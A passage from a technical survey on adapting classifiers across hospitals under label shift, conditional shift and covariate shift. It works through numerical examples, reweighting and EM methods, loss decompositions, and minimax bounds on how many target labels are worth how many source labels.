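Suppose A's training set has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and its classifier flags 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. At B it flags 34% of patients. The prevalence at B is then (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. Using the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it by 14 percentage points.

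The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for sick patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for healthy ones. No weight can exceed 1/p(y). After weighting, A's 100,000 records have an effective sample size of about 74,000.

B does not even have to retrain the classifier. If it outputs probabilities, Bayes' rule converts them directly:

q(y | x) = w(y) p(y | x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j | x).

For a patient with a 0.6 probability of disease at A, the weighted values are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for disease and 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 for no disease. The probability of disease at B is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.64), or about 0.27. Adjusting the output also avoids the problem that the effect of weights fades as deep networks train. However, the adjustment needs accurate probabilities, and retraining may still help if the model is misspecified.

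With 100 target inputs, the flagged share has a standard error of 4.7 points. Dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of about 7 points for the prevalence. A 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 33%, and over that range the same patient's probability varies from 0.10 to 0.43. These probabilities are all below one half, so a classifier that predicts the likelier class would still call this patient healthy. With 50,000 unreviewed records, the standard error for the prevalence falls to 0.3 points, plus a similar error from estimating the classifier's two rates on 50,000 of A's records.

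The correction is harder when the disease is rare. If the true prevalence were 2%, a sample of 100 patients would give a negative estimate of prevalence about a third of the time. Replacing the resulting negative weight with zero would remove every sick patient from the training data.

Treating estimated weights as exact also causes problems when samples are small. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, built sets of possible labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target examples, sets based on estimated weights contained it clearly less often. To correct this, they compute a confidence interval for each entry of C and μ, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight that fits those intervals.

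### The likelihood alternative

The confusion matrix treats every flagged patient alike, whether the classifier gave a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A method published by Saerens and colleagues in 2002 uses the probabilities themselves. It looks for the class frequencies that make B's inputs most likely, by a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM):

1. Start with A's class frequencies as the estimate for B.
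2. Adjust each B patient's probabilities to the current estimate, using the formula above.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and return to step 2 until it settles.

In the example, suppose the classifier gives only two probabilities, 0.82 for flagged patients and 0.11 for the rest, which are the true shares of sick patients in those groups at A. The estimated prevalence then falls from 50% to 35%, then 28%, then 25%, and eventually settles at 20%, the same answer as before. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to the likelihood method with such coarse probabilities. They attribute the confusion-matrix method's lower efficiency to the information this coarsening discards.

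*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. But EM assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of disease have it. Neural networks often violate this assumption, and the remedy is to rescale their outputs, using held-out source data to fit a separate correction for each class.

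On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, calibration cut the median squared error of EM's weights from 0.0105 to 0.0004. The confusion-matrix method, using probabilities instead of hard predictions, had an error of about 0.003 with or without calibration. These figures are for a strong shift, with 2,000 held-out source images and 2,000 target images.

Alexandari and colleagues also tested EM on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, 73% of which were healthy in the source. They calibrated on 500 images and drew the shifted target sample from the remaining images, roughly 3,000. Adjusting the probabilities after calibration raised accuracy by 3.8 points when the healthy share fell to 50%, and by 3.6 points when it rose to 90%. Without calibration, the gains were 2.0 and 1.4 points.

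*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM with this type of calibration as performing best, but adds that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate, a condition that later work rarely mentions. None of Alexandari and colleagues' experiments used a target sample of close to 60 examples. Chow's estimator has the smallest possible large-sample variance within a broad family of methods. It improved most when target inputs far outnumbered source examples, which is the reverse of B's situation.

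### How little target data is enough

Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, work out the best rate that any method can guarantee for two classes. They measure the excess risk, which is the error rate at B beyond that of the best possible classifier. With n source examples and m unlabelled target inputs, it shrinks like

max( n^(−2α/(2α+d)), 1/m )^((1+β)/2).

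Here d is the number of inputs, α (at most 1) measures how smooth the densities within each class are, and β is larger when fewer patients are close to the decision boundary. The first term is the error from estimating what sick and healthy patients look like, and A's records alone are enough to reduce it. The second is the error from estimating the prevalence. If the target inputs have labels, the only change in the rate is that n becomes n + m. A source example is therefore as useful as a labelled target example for learning what each class looks like, which is not true under covariate shift.

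With ten input variables, α = 1 and β = 1, A's 100,000 records make the first term 0.15. The second term is smaller than that with the inputs of just seven target records. Learning from 60 labelled target records alone gives a rate of 0.51. These figures leave out constants, so they are not error rates, but they suggest that B has much to gain from A's data if label shift holds. The result also assumes that neither class is very rare at either hospital.

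### Shrinking uncertain weights

With more classes and few target inputs, the estimated weights can be so noisy that no correction would be better. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, deal with this in two stages. They write the weights as w = 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no shift, and estimate θ by minimising

‖Ĉθ − (μ̂ − Ĉ1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

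where Ĉ1 gives the shares of the predictions at A. The penalty Δ keeps the estimate stable when the confusion matrix is nearly singular, meaning that it barely has an inverse. They then apply only part of the estimated shift:

ŵ = 1 + λθ̂.

As with flattening, λ runs from 0 (source-only training) to 1 (full correction). In the worked example, λ = 0.5 gives weights of 0.7 and 1.3, which would be the full correction if the prevalence at B were 35%.

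How much to shrink depends on the size of the shift relative to its uncertainty. The λ that minimises the expected squared error in the prevalence is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the true shift and e is the standard error. With a standard error of 7 points, the best λ is 0.95 for a shift of 30 points, so shrinking hardly helps, but about 0.34 for a shift of 5 points. B can't calculate the best λ because it doesn't know the true shift. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues derive a rule from an assumed maximum shift, but it only sets λ to either 0 or 1, and they would prefer a rule that adapts to the data.

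They tested intermediate values on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Five of the ten digits each made up 1% of the 1,000 source images, while all ten were equally common in the target. The true weights were therefore 10 for the rare digits and 0.53 for the others, which reduces the effective sample size to about 190.

With very few target inputs, source-only training was the most accurate. Partial correction did best between 10 and 500 inputs, and full correction did best above 1,000. In a second experiment, with 5,000 training images and randomly drawn class frequencies, full correction again became the most accurate only after several hundred target inputs. In both experiments, full correction needed more target inputs to do best when the base classifier was worse. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that, when target inputs were few, partial correction improved accuracy by at least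 10% over both source-only training and full correction. That comparison shows what a well-chosen λ can achieve, but B would have to choose its λ without seeing those results.

Even accurate weights may not improve the classifier. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, with 10,000 source and 10,000 target images, training with estimated weights was about as accurate as source-only training. Even the true weights barely helped, so errors in the weights cannot explain the result. The classifier was a deep network, so the weights' effect may have faded during training, but the experiment did not test this. It also included no target-only baseline.

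### Continuous outcomes

If the outcome is a number, such as tumour volume, there are no classes to count and the weight w(y) is a whole function. *Learning under Target Shift* estimates it from the equation

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y | x) dy.

The left side is the ratio for a patient's measurements, and the right side averages the weight w over the outcomes that such patients have at A. Recovering w means undoing that average. If two outcomes produce nearly the same measurements, very different weights for them fit the equation almost equally well, so small sampling errors can greatly change the estimate of w.

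The paper proves that, with n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs, the error of its estimate shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where a larger ι means a smoother weight function. For ι = 1 the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. To guarantee that the final predictor learns from N weighted examples at the best general rate, n must be at least of order N² when ι = 1. A thousand training examples would then require about a million target inputs, far more than a yes/no diagnosis needs.

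### When the correction fails

A poor base classifier makes the estimate noisy. If it flagged 50% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, the formula would divide by 0.05 instead of 0.7. With 100 target inputs, the standard error of the prevalence would be about 100 percentage points, which makes the estimate useless. With 50,000 inputs, it would still be 4.5 points.

With several classes, a classifier can be accurate overall and still confuse two of them. The confusion matrix C is then nearly singular, and the weights for those two classes are unreliable. Lipton and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of C and is zero when C has no inverse. They suggest leaving all weights at 1 if σ is too small. B could also merge the confused classes or use predicted probabilities, which help when the classifier never predicts a rare class.

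More data cannot fix the error caused by a change in the inputs within a class. Suppose B's healthy patients are older than A's and the classifier flags 30% of them instead of 20%. If the true prevalence is 20%, it flags 42% of all patients, and the formula estimates a prevalence of 31% however many records B supplies. In Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' error bound, the term for such changes is twice as large with full correction as with none. González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and found that methods that handle changed class frequencies well can fail under other kinds, and that no method they tested was robust to all of them.

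Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check, without target labels, whether only the class frequencies changed. B reweights A's records by class and compares their inputs with its own, much as kernel mean matching does. A difference larger than sampling error suggests that something else changed too. But with 60 records, only a large difference would be detectable.

A few labels can help more. In the worked example, 34% of B's patients were flagged, which implies a prevalence of 20% under label shift. If covariate shift holds instead and the flag is the only input, flagged patients still have an 82% chance of disease and the others 11%, which implies a prevalence of 35%. Among 60 patients, B would expect 12 to be sick under label shift and 21 under covariate shift, so confirming those 60 diagnoses would let B choose the right assumption about nine times in ten.

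## When the relation between inputs and labels changes

Covariate-shift and label-shift corrections each assume that part of the relation between measurements and outcomes is the same at both hospitals. Under conditional shift, patients with identical measurements have different risks at A and B. Weights computed from the measurements alone cannot detect or correct this difference. The usual cause is a variable that affects the outcome but is missing from the records.

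### A treatment missing from the records

Suppose the hospitals want to predict which patients will develop a complication, and the only input is whether the illness is mild or severe. A drug lowers a severe patient's risk from 80% to 20%, but neither hospital records who receives it. Doctors give it to 10% of severe patients at A and 90% at B. Mild patients never receive it and have a 10% risk at both hospitals.

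A severe patient's risk is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% at A, and 26% at B. Severe patients make up 25% of A's records and 75% of B's patients, so the exact input weights are 3 for severe patients and 0.33 for mild ones.

A classifier that makes a separate prediction for each severity learns from A's records to flag severe patients. Weighting does not change this, because all severe patients at A get the same weight and most of them have complications. The weighted error on A's records gives an estimate of 22% for the classifier's error at B, but its true error there is 58%. Flagging nobody at B would have had an error of 22%.

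With a cruder model, the weights increase the error. Suppose a shallow decision tree puts mild and severe patients in the same leaf, so they all get the same prediction. Without weights, 26% of the patients in the leaf have complications, so the tree flags nobody. Weighting raises that share to 58%, so the tree flags everybody. In B, 22% of patients have complications, so the exact weights raise the tree's error there from 22% to 78%.

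| Model and training | Patients flagged | Error at A | Weighted estimate of error at B | True error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions, with or without weights | Severe | 14% | 22% | 58% |
| Shared leaf, no weights | None | 26% | 58% | 22% |
| Shared leaf, exact weights | All | 74% | 42% | 78% |
| Separate predictions, drug recorded | Severe without the drug | 12.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

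More unlabelled records from B would not reveal the problem. Suppose a Hospital C had B's mix of patients but A's habits in prescribing the drug. Its inputs would look the same as B's, so any method that uses no labels from the target hospital would give both hospitals the same classifier. The classifier that flags severe patients is wrong for 22% of patients at C and 58% at B.

The label-shift formula fails here too. The same classifier flags 71% of A's patients with complications and 9% of A's patients without them, but it flags 75% of all patients at B. The formula therefore estimates that 106% of B's patients have complications, an impossible result that at least makes the failure visible.

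A small labeled sample from B is enough to detect the change. A sample of 60 patients would include about 45 severe patients, about 12 of whom would have complications. The chance that more than half of the severe patients in the sample would have complications is below one in a thousand, so a classifier trained only on the target sample would almost always learn not to flag severe patients.

### Dividing up a drop in accuracy

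Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a way to measure how much of a classifier's extra error comes from each kind of change. Let r_p(x) and r_q(x) be the classifier's expected loss on patients with measurements x at A and at B. The two can be compared only for patients who occur at both hospitals, so the method uses a shared population s, with density proportional to pq/(p + q). The increase in risk then splits into three parts:

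R_q(f) − R_p(f) = (E_s[r_p] − E_p[r_p]) + E_s[r_q − r_p] + (E_q[r_q] − E_s[r_q]).

The middle part changes the relation between inputs and labels while holding the inputs fixed. The first part changes the inputs from A's patients to the shared population, and the last changes them from the shared population to B's patients.

In the drug example, half of the shared population is severe. The error of the classifier that flags severe patients rises from 14% to 18%, then to 42%, then to 58%. The conditional part is therefore 24 of the 44 points, and the two input parts make up the other 20. If only the inputs had changed, however, the error would have risen by 8 points. The last part, from 42% to 58%, is large because it uses B's error rates, and severe patients are both more common at B and harder for A's classifier. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two input parts can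 be somewhat arbitrary. A large input part does not guarantee that reweighting will help.

The method estimates the parts by training a classifier to tell source from target and using its probabilities to reweight both samples towards the shared population. The source weights are proportional to q/(p + q), the relative weight with α = 0.5, so they cannot become extreme. The method needs target labels, but fewer than training a new classifier would. With 60 labels, the conditional part in the drug example would have a standard error of about five points, so Hospital B could detect a part of 24 points but not one of 5.

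### How common conditional shift is

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to five tabular datasets, three from US census data and two from traffic records. Most of the 169 source–target pairs were US states. The conditional part made up over half the loss in 87.2% of the pairs that lost more than eight points of accuracy, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.

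They also picked seven pairs to show a range of shifts. The table gives the results for boosted decision trees.

| Prediction task | Source and target | Accuracy lost, in points | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
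| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift by sampling the age groups unevenly. Among the natural shifts, only those over time were mainly changes in the inputs. A hospital that updates its own classifier may therefore have more reason to reweight than one that uses records from elsewhere.

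Conditional shift also made it harder to choose a model using source data. Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and compared their accuracy on the source and the target. For the shift in age, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy. It explained 19% from California to Puerto Rico and 4% from California to Oregon.

The study has since grown to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Its 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, first posted in 2023), still finds that conditional shift is the most common kind. It also finds that distributionally robust methods, which train for the worst case among populations close to the source, do no better than ordinary training.

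Other evidence links the loss of accuracy to changes in class frequencies instead. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes/no tasks, including hospital readmission, sepsis and diabetes. Accuracy loss on the new population correlated at about 0.7 with the change in class frequencies and had no clear relation to their measure of conditional shift. An exploratory analysis suggested that changes in the inputs might explain much of what remained.

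The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gardner and colleagues correlated losses across tasks, while Liu and colleagues divided up the loss within each pair. A hidden variable can change the class frequencies and the conditional probabilities together, so a correlation with changes in class frequencies does not rule out changes in the conditional probabilities. In Gardner and colleagues' tests, methods designed to be robust to changed class frequencies did not close the gap and often lowered accuracy on both populations. But those methods used no target data, so the tests did not cover estimators that work from a target sample. The datasets also differ, neither collection is a random sample of real problems, and Liu and colleagues had no medical data.

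Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain why several kinds of shift tend to occur together. Suppose a hidden variable u affects both the inputs and the label, and that only its distribution differs between the hospitals. The probability of the label at B is then

q(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) q(u | x).

Only the second factor differs between the two hospitals. In the drug example, u is the treatment, and averaging over it gives 74% at A and 26% at B. Because u also affects the inputs, p(x), p(y) and p(x | y) generally change too, which violates the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

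Reddy and colleagues report signs of every kind of shift in eight of the TableShift datasets. They measure conditional shift as the information that the population's identity adds about the label once the inputs are known. This cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes/no label, but seven of their eight estimates are close to 2, which makes them hard to interpret. The theoretical argument does not depend on these estimates, but they are poor evidence of how large conditional shift is.

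### Recording the missing variable

If the relation between inputs and labels changes because of a hidden variable, recording that variable can restore covariate shift. In the drug example, patients with the same severity and treatment have the same risk at both hospitals. A's records include 2,500 severe patients who received the drug, enough to learn that such patients usually do well. A classifier that uses both severity and treatment has an error of 17.5% at B, lower than that of any classifier that uses severity alone.

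Cai and colleagues tested this on census data by predicting employment in Maryland from records in West Virginia. They deliberately left out education, which is higher on average in Maryland. The classifier scored 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the loss to conditional shift. Adding education raised the score to 70%, but they already knew it was the missing variable because they had removed it.

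Liu and colleagues analyzed the move from California to Puerto Rico and found the largest conditional differences among college-educated people in fields such as business and education. These jobs depend on communication, so they guessed that English proficiency would help and added it to the inputs. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota. They had 4,000 records from each target, many more than the number of labels Hospital B has.

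An added variable can also make the density ratio more extreme. When the drug is recorded, a severe patient at A who received it has a weight of 27, and the effective sample size of A's 100,000 records falls from about 43,000 to 5,500. Reddy and colleagues prove more generally that informative extra variables reduce conditional shift but increase the shift in the inputs. The extreme weights do no harm if the model is flexible enough to be trained without weights.

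Extra inputs can help even when they do not cause the outcome. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, boosted trees averaged 69.9% accuracy on new populations using only inputs judged to cause the outcome, and 77.0% using all available inputs. Accuracy on the source also rose, by four points, so part of the gain came from better prediction in general and not from less shift.

Reweighting can work well when only the inputs have changed. In another of Cai and colleagues' tests, the source included people of all ages but too many aged 25 or under. Weighting raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the source contained only people aged 25 or under, the decomposition indicated that the problem was missing kinds of people, and the remedy was to collect data on older adults.

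### Adapting with 32 target labels

Often the missing variable is unknown or impossible to collect. A few target labels can then correct the classifier directly. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by predicting income, a change of address and public health insurance from census data. Each of 51 regions (the 50 states and one more) served as the source for each of the others, which gave 7,650 source-target pairs across the three tasks. The study compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations. The decomposition again attributed most of the loss to conditional shift.

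Their own method has three steps:

1. Write each person's record as text, with the name of the state, and have a pretrained language model convert it into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding.
2. Train a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 labelled source records.
3. Continue training the network on 32 labelled target records.

The embedding adds general knowledge from the language model's training, such as what an occupation involves. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this knowledge can partly make up for missing variables. They scored each classifier by macro F1, which measures how well it identifies each class and weights both classes equally.

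For public health insurance, fine-tuning on the 32 labels added an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs. The average gain was 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shift and 5.8 points over the strongest 100, so fine-tuning helped most where weighting the inputs is least useful. On the same 500 pairs, the fine-tuned network also beat boosted trees trained on the source by 2.2 points.

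The embeddings alone were less reliable. On the 500 hardest pairs of each task, they improved a source-only network by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for changes of address, but made it worse for health insurance. A second measure counts only pairs where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one point. On this measure, fine-tuning on 32 labels raised the embedding method's share of wins from 85% to 86% for income, 78% to 86% for changes of address, and 45% to 56% for health insurance.

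Fine-tuning the whole network worked about as well as fine-tuning a small set of added parameters. Adding an embedding of the economy section of each state's Wikipedia article raised the fine-tuned network's score by another 1.4 points on health insurance but lowered it on changes of address.

#### Splitting 64 labels

Every method used 32 target labels for validation, which here meant choosing training settings such as the learning rate. Fine-tuning used another 32, so these gains reflect the difference between using 64 target labels and using 32, rather than between 32 and none.

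Zeng and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which both versions had 64 labels. One used all 64 for validation, and the other used 32 for validation and 32 for fine-tuning. Over the 500 hardest pairs of each task, the even split was clearly better for health insurance and changes of address, but only marginally better for income. They did not test other splits, so the best one is unknown.

Hospital B could not copy this design exactly, because the validation sets had equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If one patient in ten has the disease, B would have to confirm the diagnoses of about 160 patients to find the 16 sick ones needed for one set.

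The 22 algorithms did not include density-ratio weighting or a conventional classifier trained only on the target labels. The closest comparison to target-only training was GPT-4o mini, a general language model, with 32 labelled target examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned network did much better. The results are good evidence for fine-tuning over source-only training under conditional shift, but they don't show whether a simple model fitted to the same 64 labels would have done as well.

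No later study appears to have repeated the 32-label test. The closest recent work, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), adapts networks pretrained on tabular data and includes transfers between states. Across five datasets, its method raised the average score of one such network, TabPFN, on the worst-served subgroup from 48 to 73. That is a large gain for those subgroups, but it does not measure how much 32 labels from a new state help.

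### Evidence from studies at many sites

Social scientists face a similar problem when they run the same experiment at several sites and want to know whether an effect measured at one, such as the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated groups, will hold at another. If the participants' recorded characteristics explained the differences between sites, reweighting one site's participants to resemble another's would make the results agree.

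*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examines this problem using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. After adjustment for the recorded characteristics, 95% confidence intervals still missed the other site's result too often, in some cases more often than without adjustment. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

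These miss rates come from estimates of average effects, not from classifiers, so they do not translate into misdiagnosis rates. They show that adjusting for the recorded variables can leave most of a difference unexplained. On a standardised scale, though, the conditional shift was often smaller than the shift in the recorded characteristics, so the size of the input shift may give a rough idea of how much else has changed.

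A large source sample can make the error harder to notice. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) estimates quantities for one US state from another state's census income data. The samples are so large that ordinary confidence intervals are very narrow, and these intervals often miss the true value because they do not account for differences between the states. The paper's own estimators allow for such differences and do much better, but their intervals still miss too often for several states, including California and New York.

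### Images and text

Covariate shift is more plausible when people assign the labels by looking at the input. If annotators mark photographs as cats or dogs, the photograph usually contains everything they need, and changing the camera or the lighting doesn't change which animal it shows. Liu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both contrast images with tabular data in this way. Liu and colleagues extend the contrast to text and add an exception for very noisy labels.

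For Hospital B, how the label was produced therefore matters more than the type of file. If the same panel of radiologists reads scans from both hospitals by the same rules, the relation between scan and label should be fairly stable. A label that records whether the patient survived also depends on treatment and other things the scan does not show.

Even with images, a method that corrects the inputs can create conditional shift. Cai and colleagues examined a neural network that classified land use from satellite pictures, using those from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target. DANN trained the network to produce similar internal features for both periods. This reduced the loss from changes in the features but increased the loss from changes in the relation between features and labels. DANN was no more accurate on the target pictures than ordinary training.

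## How many source labels one target label is worth

A few dozen target labels can correct errors that input weights cannot. The number of Hospital A's labels that each target label replaces depends on how the two populations differ, and theorists have worked out this relationship using minimax rates. A minimax rate describes how quickly the best possible method's error on the hardest problem of a given kind shrinks as the samples grow. Rates leave out constant factors, so the label counts calculated from them below are only rough guides.

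### Learning without target labels

Suppose first that Hospital B has no confirmed diagnoses but as many unreviewed records as it likes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered three assumptions that might let B learn from A's labels anyway:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The input distributions are similar, meaning that wherever two classifiers in the family disagree, the region contains about the same share of A's patients as of B's.
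- At least one classifier in the family has a low error at both hospitals.

They prove that covariate shift plus only one of the other two assumptions is not enough. For any method and any number of records at B, there is a problem that satisfies both assumptions but on which the method has at least a 50% chance of misdiagnosing at least half of B's patients. The second and third assumptions together are enough, even for training only on source data, and also assuming covariate shift doesn't improve the result.

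A simplified version of one of their examples illustrates the first failure. Suppose laboratory results are reported to three decimal places. All of A's patients are healthy and have results ending in an odd digit, while all of B's are sick and have results ending in an even digit. Covariate shift holds because no result occurs at both hospitals with different risks. The two distributions are also almost indistinguishable by any single cut-off. Yet a cut-off learned from A's records is wrong for nearly everyone at B. Ben-David and colleagues add that the outcome would be the same if even-digit results occurred at A with a tiny probability. The density ratio would then exist, but A's sample would contain almost none of the records that need large weights.

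Another pair of examples concerns reweighting. Suppose patients have scores from 0 to 1, with A's spread evenly over that range and B's all above 0.9. At A, patients are sick if they score below 0.7 or above 0.9, and healthy in between. The classifier must call everyone below some cut-off sick and everyone above it healthy. Source-only training sets the cut-off at 0.7, so the classifier misdiagnoses 10% of A's patients and calls all of B's healthy. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1, so the classifier calls all of B's patients sick.

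Reweighting lowers the error at B from 100% to zero if B's patients are sick, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are healthy. As with Hospitals B and C in the drug example, no method could tell the two cases apart without a target label, but here a single confirmed diagnosis would be enough. As described, the second case violates covariate shift, but Ben-David and colleagues use the odd-and-even trick to build a pair of cases that both satisfy it.

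### When risk changes smoothly

The odd-and-even example works only because the risk jumps between neighbouring values. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, rule this out by assuming that patients with similar measurements have similar risks. A's records can then help with a patient at B if they include similar patients, and how much they help depends on how many similar patients there are.

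To measure this, they draw a ball of radius r around a typical B patient, which contains everyone whose measurements are within distance r. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which

P(ball) ≥ C · Q(ball) · r^γ

holds for every such ball and some fixed C above zero. P(ball) and Q(ball) are the shares of A's and B's patients inside it, and r is a fraction of the largest possible distance. If γ is zero, A's share is never less than a fixed fraction of B's. If γ is large, A may have very few patients who closely resemble some of B's.

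The best achievable excess error, beyond that of the ideal classifier, is then of order

(n_source^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_target)^(−(1+β)/d₀).

Here α (at most 1) measures how smoothly the risk changes, and β is larger when fewer patients have a risk close to 50%. If B's patients are spread fairly evenly over a region of dimension d, then d₀ = 2 + d/α. The first term in the brackets is the number of target labels that A's sample is worth. The table gives this number for 100,000 source labels, with α = 1.

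| How the source covers the target | γ | Worth in target labels |
|---|---|---|
| One input, density ratio has a maximum | 0 | 100,000 |
| One input, source density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from some point | 1 | 5,600 |
| One input, source density falls with the cube of that distance | 3 | 320 |
| Ten inputs vary freely at A, but B's patients occupy a two-dimensional surface | 8 | 46 |
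| Some of B's patients are unlike any of A's | ∞ | 1 |

In the fourth case, B's 60 labels contribute more than A's 100,000. B's patients might lie on such a surface if B is a specialist clinic that treats one condition and two underlying factors determine all ten measurements. Most of A's records would then describe patients very different from B's.

Two well-separated Gaussian populations also have an infinite exponent. Kpotufe and Martinet suggest that the difficulty Cortes and colleagues found with importance weighting in such cases may affect every method. Their suggestion applies to methods that assume only smoothness. Ge and colleagues showed that a correctly specified model with few coefficients can still do well.

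#### A perfect density ratio does not improve the rate

Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bound applies even to classifiers that know both input distributions exactly. Such a classifier could calculate every weight without error, but it could not improve on the rate above by more than a constant factor. The result therefore concerns scarce labels, since knowing the target distribution amounts to having unlimited target inputs.

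Unweighted k-nearest neighbours achieves this rate. It pools the labelled records from both hospitals, finds the k closest to a new patient and predicts the majority diagnosis among them. The right k depends on γ, α and the sample sizes. Only the nearest records affect the prediction, and these are the relevant ones, so A's other patients don't need to be down-weighted. Nearest neighbours can represent any smooth risk, so the model is not misspecified.

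B can still use unreviewed records to choose which diagnoses to confirm. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a procedure that requests an unlabelled patient's diagnosis only if fewer than k of the 2k records closest to that patient have labels. It checks this for a range of values of k. The resulting classifier nearly achieves the best rate without requiring γ to be known, and the procedure probably requests no labels if A's coverage is good enough.

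#### Targets near a surface

Real patients rarely lie exactly on a two-dimensional surface. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, allow them to be up to a distance ρ away from it. They study the prediction of a number, not a class, under covariate shift. If the source varies in D dimensions and the surface has d, the squared error for a relation of smoothness β is of order

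(n_source + n_target · ρ^(−(D−d)))^(−2β/(2β+D))

as long as ρ is above a threshold. Each target label is then worth ρ^(−(D−d)) source labels. With ten dimensions, a two-dimensional surface and ρ = 0.5, on a scale where A's inputs run from −2 to 2, that is 256 source labels. B's 60 labels would add the equivalent of about 15,000 to A's 100,000.

The value of a target label rises steeply as ρ falls, until ρ reaches

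(n_source^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + n_target)^(−1/(2β+d)).

Below this threshold, the rate is the same as if the patients were exactly on the surface. This change is the phase transition in the paper's title. With 100,000 source labels, 60 target labels and β = 1, the threshold is about 0.31, and one target label there is worth roughly 11,000 source labels. The optimal method fits a low-degree polynomial to the pooled records around each patient. It doesn't use a density ratio, which doesn't exist when ρ is zero.

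### A transfer exponent for a fixed family of classifiers

Nearest neighbours learn slowly with many inputs, so a hospital with 60 labels would usually restrict itself to a small family, such as linear boundaries. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, define a different exponent for this situation. Write E_p(h) and E_q(h) for a classifier's excess error at A and at B, meaning its error rate minus the lowest in the family. The transfer exponent r is the smallest number for which

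E_q(h)^r ≤ C · E_p(h)

holds for every classifier h in the family and some constant C.

Suppose the classifier is a single cut-off on a score. B's patients are spread evenly around the correct cut-off, while A has few patients near it, with a density proportional to the distance from it. Misplacing the cut-off by a distance t then misdiagnoses a share of B's patients proportional to t and a share of A's proportional to t², so the exponent r is 2. With C = 1, an excess error of 0.01% at A allows an excess error of up to 1% at B. If r were 4, it would allow up to 10%.

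This exponent depends on the family of classifiers as well as on the populations. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which A's patients lie on one sphere and B's on a larger one with the same centre. No patient occurs in both populations, so the density ratio is useless and the ball-based exponent is infinite. But every linear boundary through the centre divides both spheres in the same proportions, so r is 1 and A's labels are as good as B's. The exponent can be below 1 if A has more patients near the boundary than B does.

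Let d be the family's VC dimension, which measures its flexibility. The best error that any method can guarantee at B is then of order

min{ (d/n_source)^(1/((2−β_p) r)), (d/n_target)^(1/(2−β_q)) }.

β_p and β_q lie between 0 and 1 and are larger when the labels are less noisy near the boundary. The first term is the error of source-only training, and the second is the error of target-only training. So the better of the two is optimal up to constants, and combining the samples cannot improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor. The hard problems in the proof all share the same pair of input distributions, so knowing the density ratio does not help either.

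### The crossover

If the noise is the same at both hospitals, the two terms are equal when

d/n_target = (d/n_source)^(1/r),

which gives

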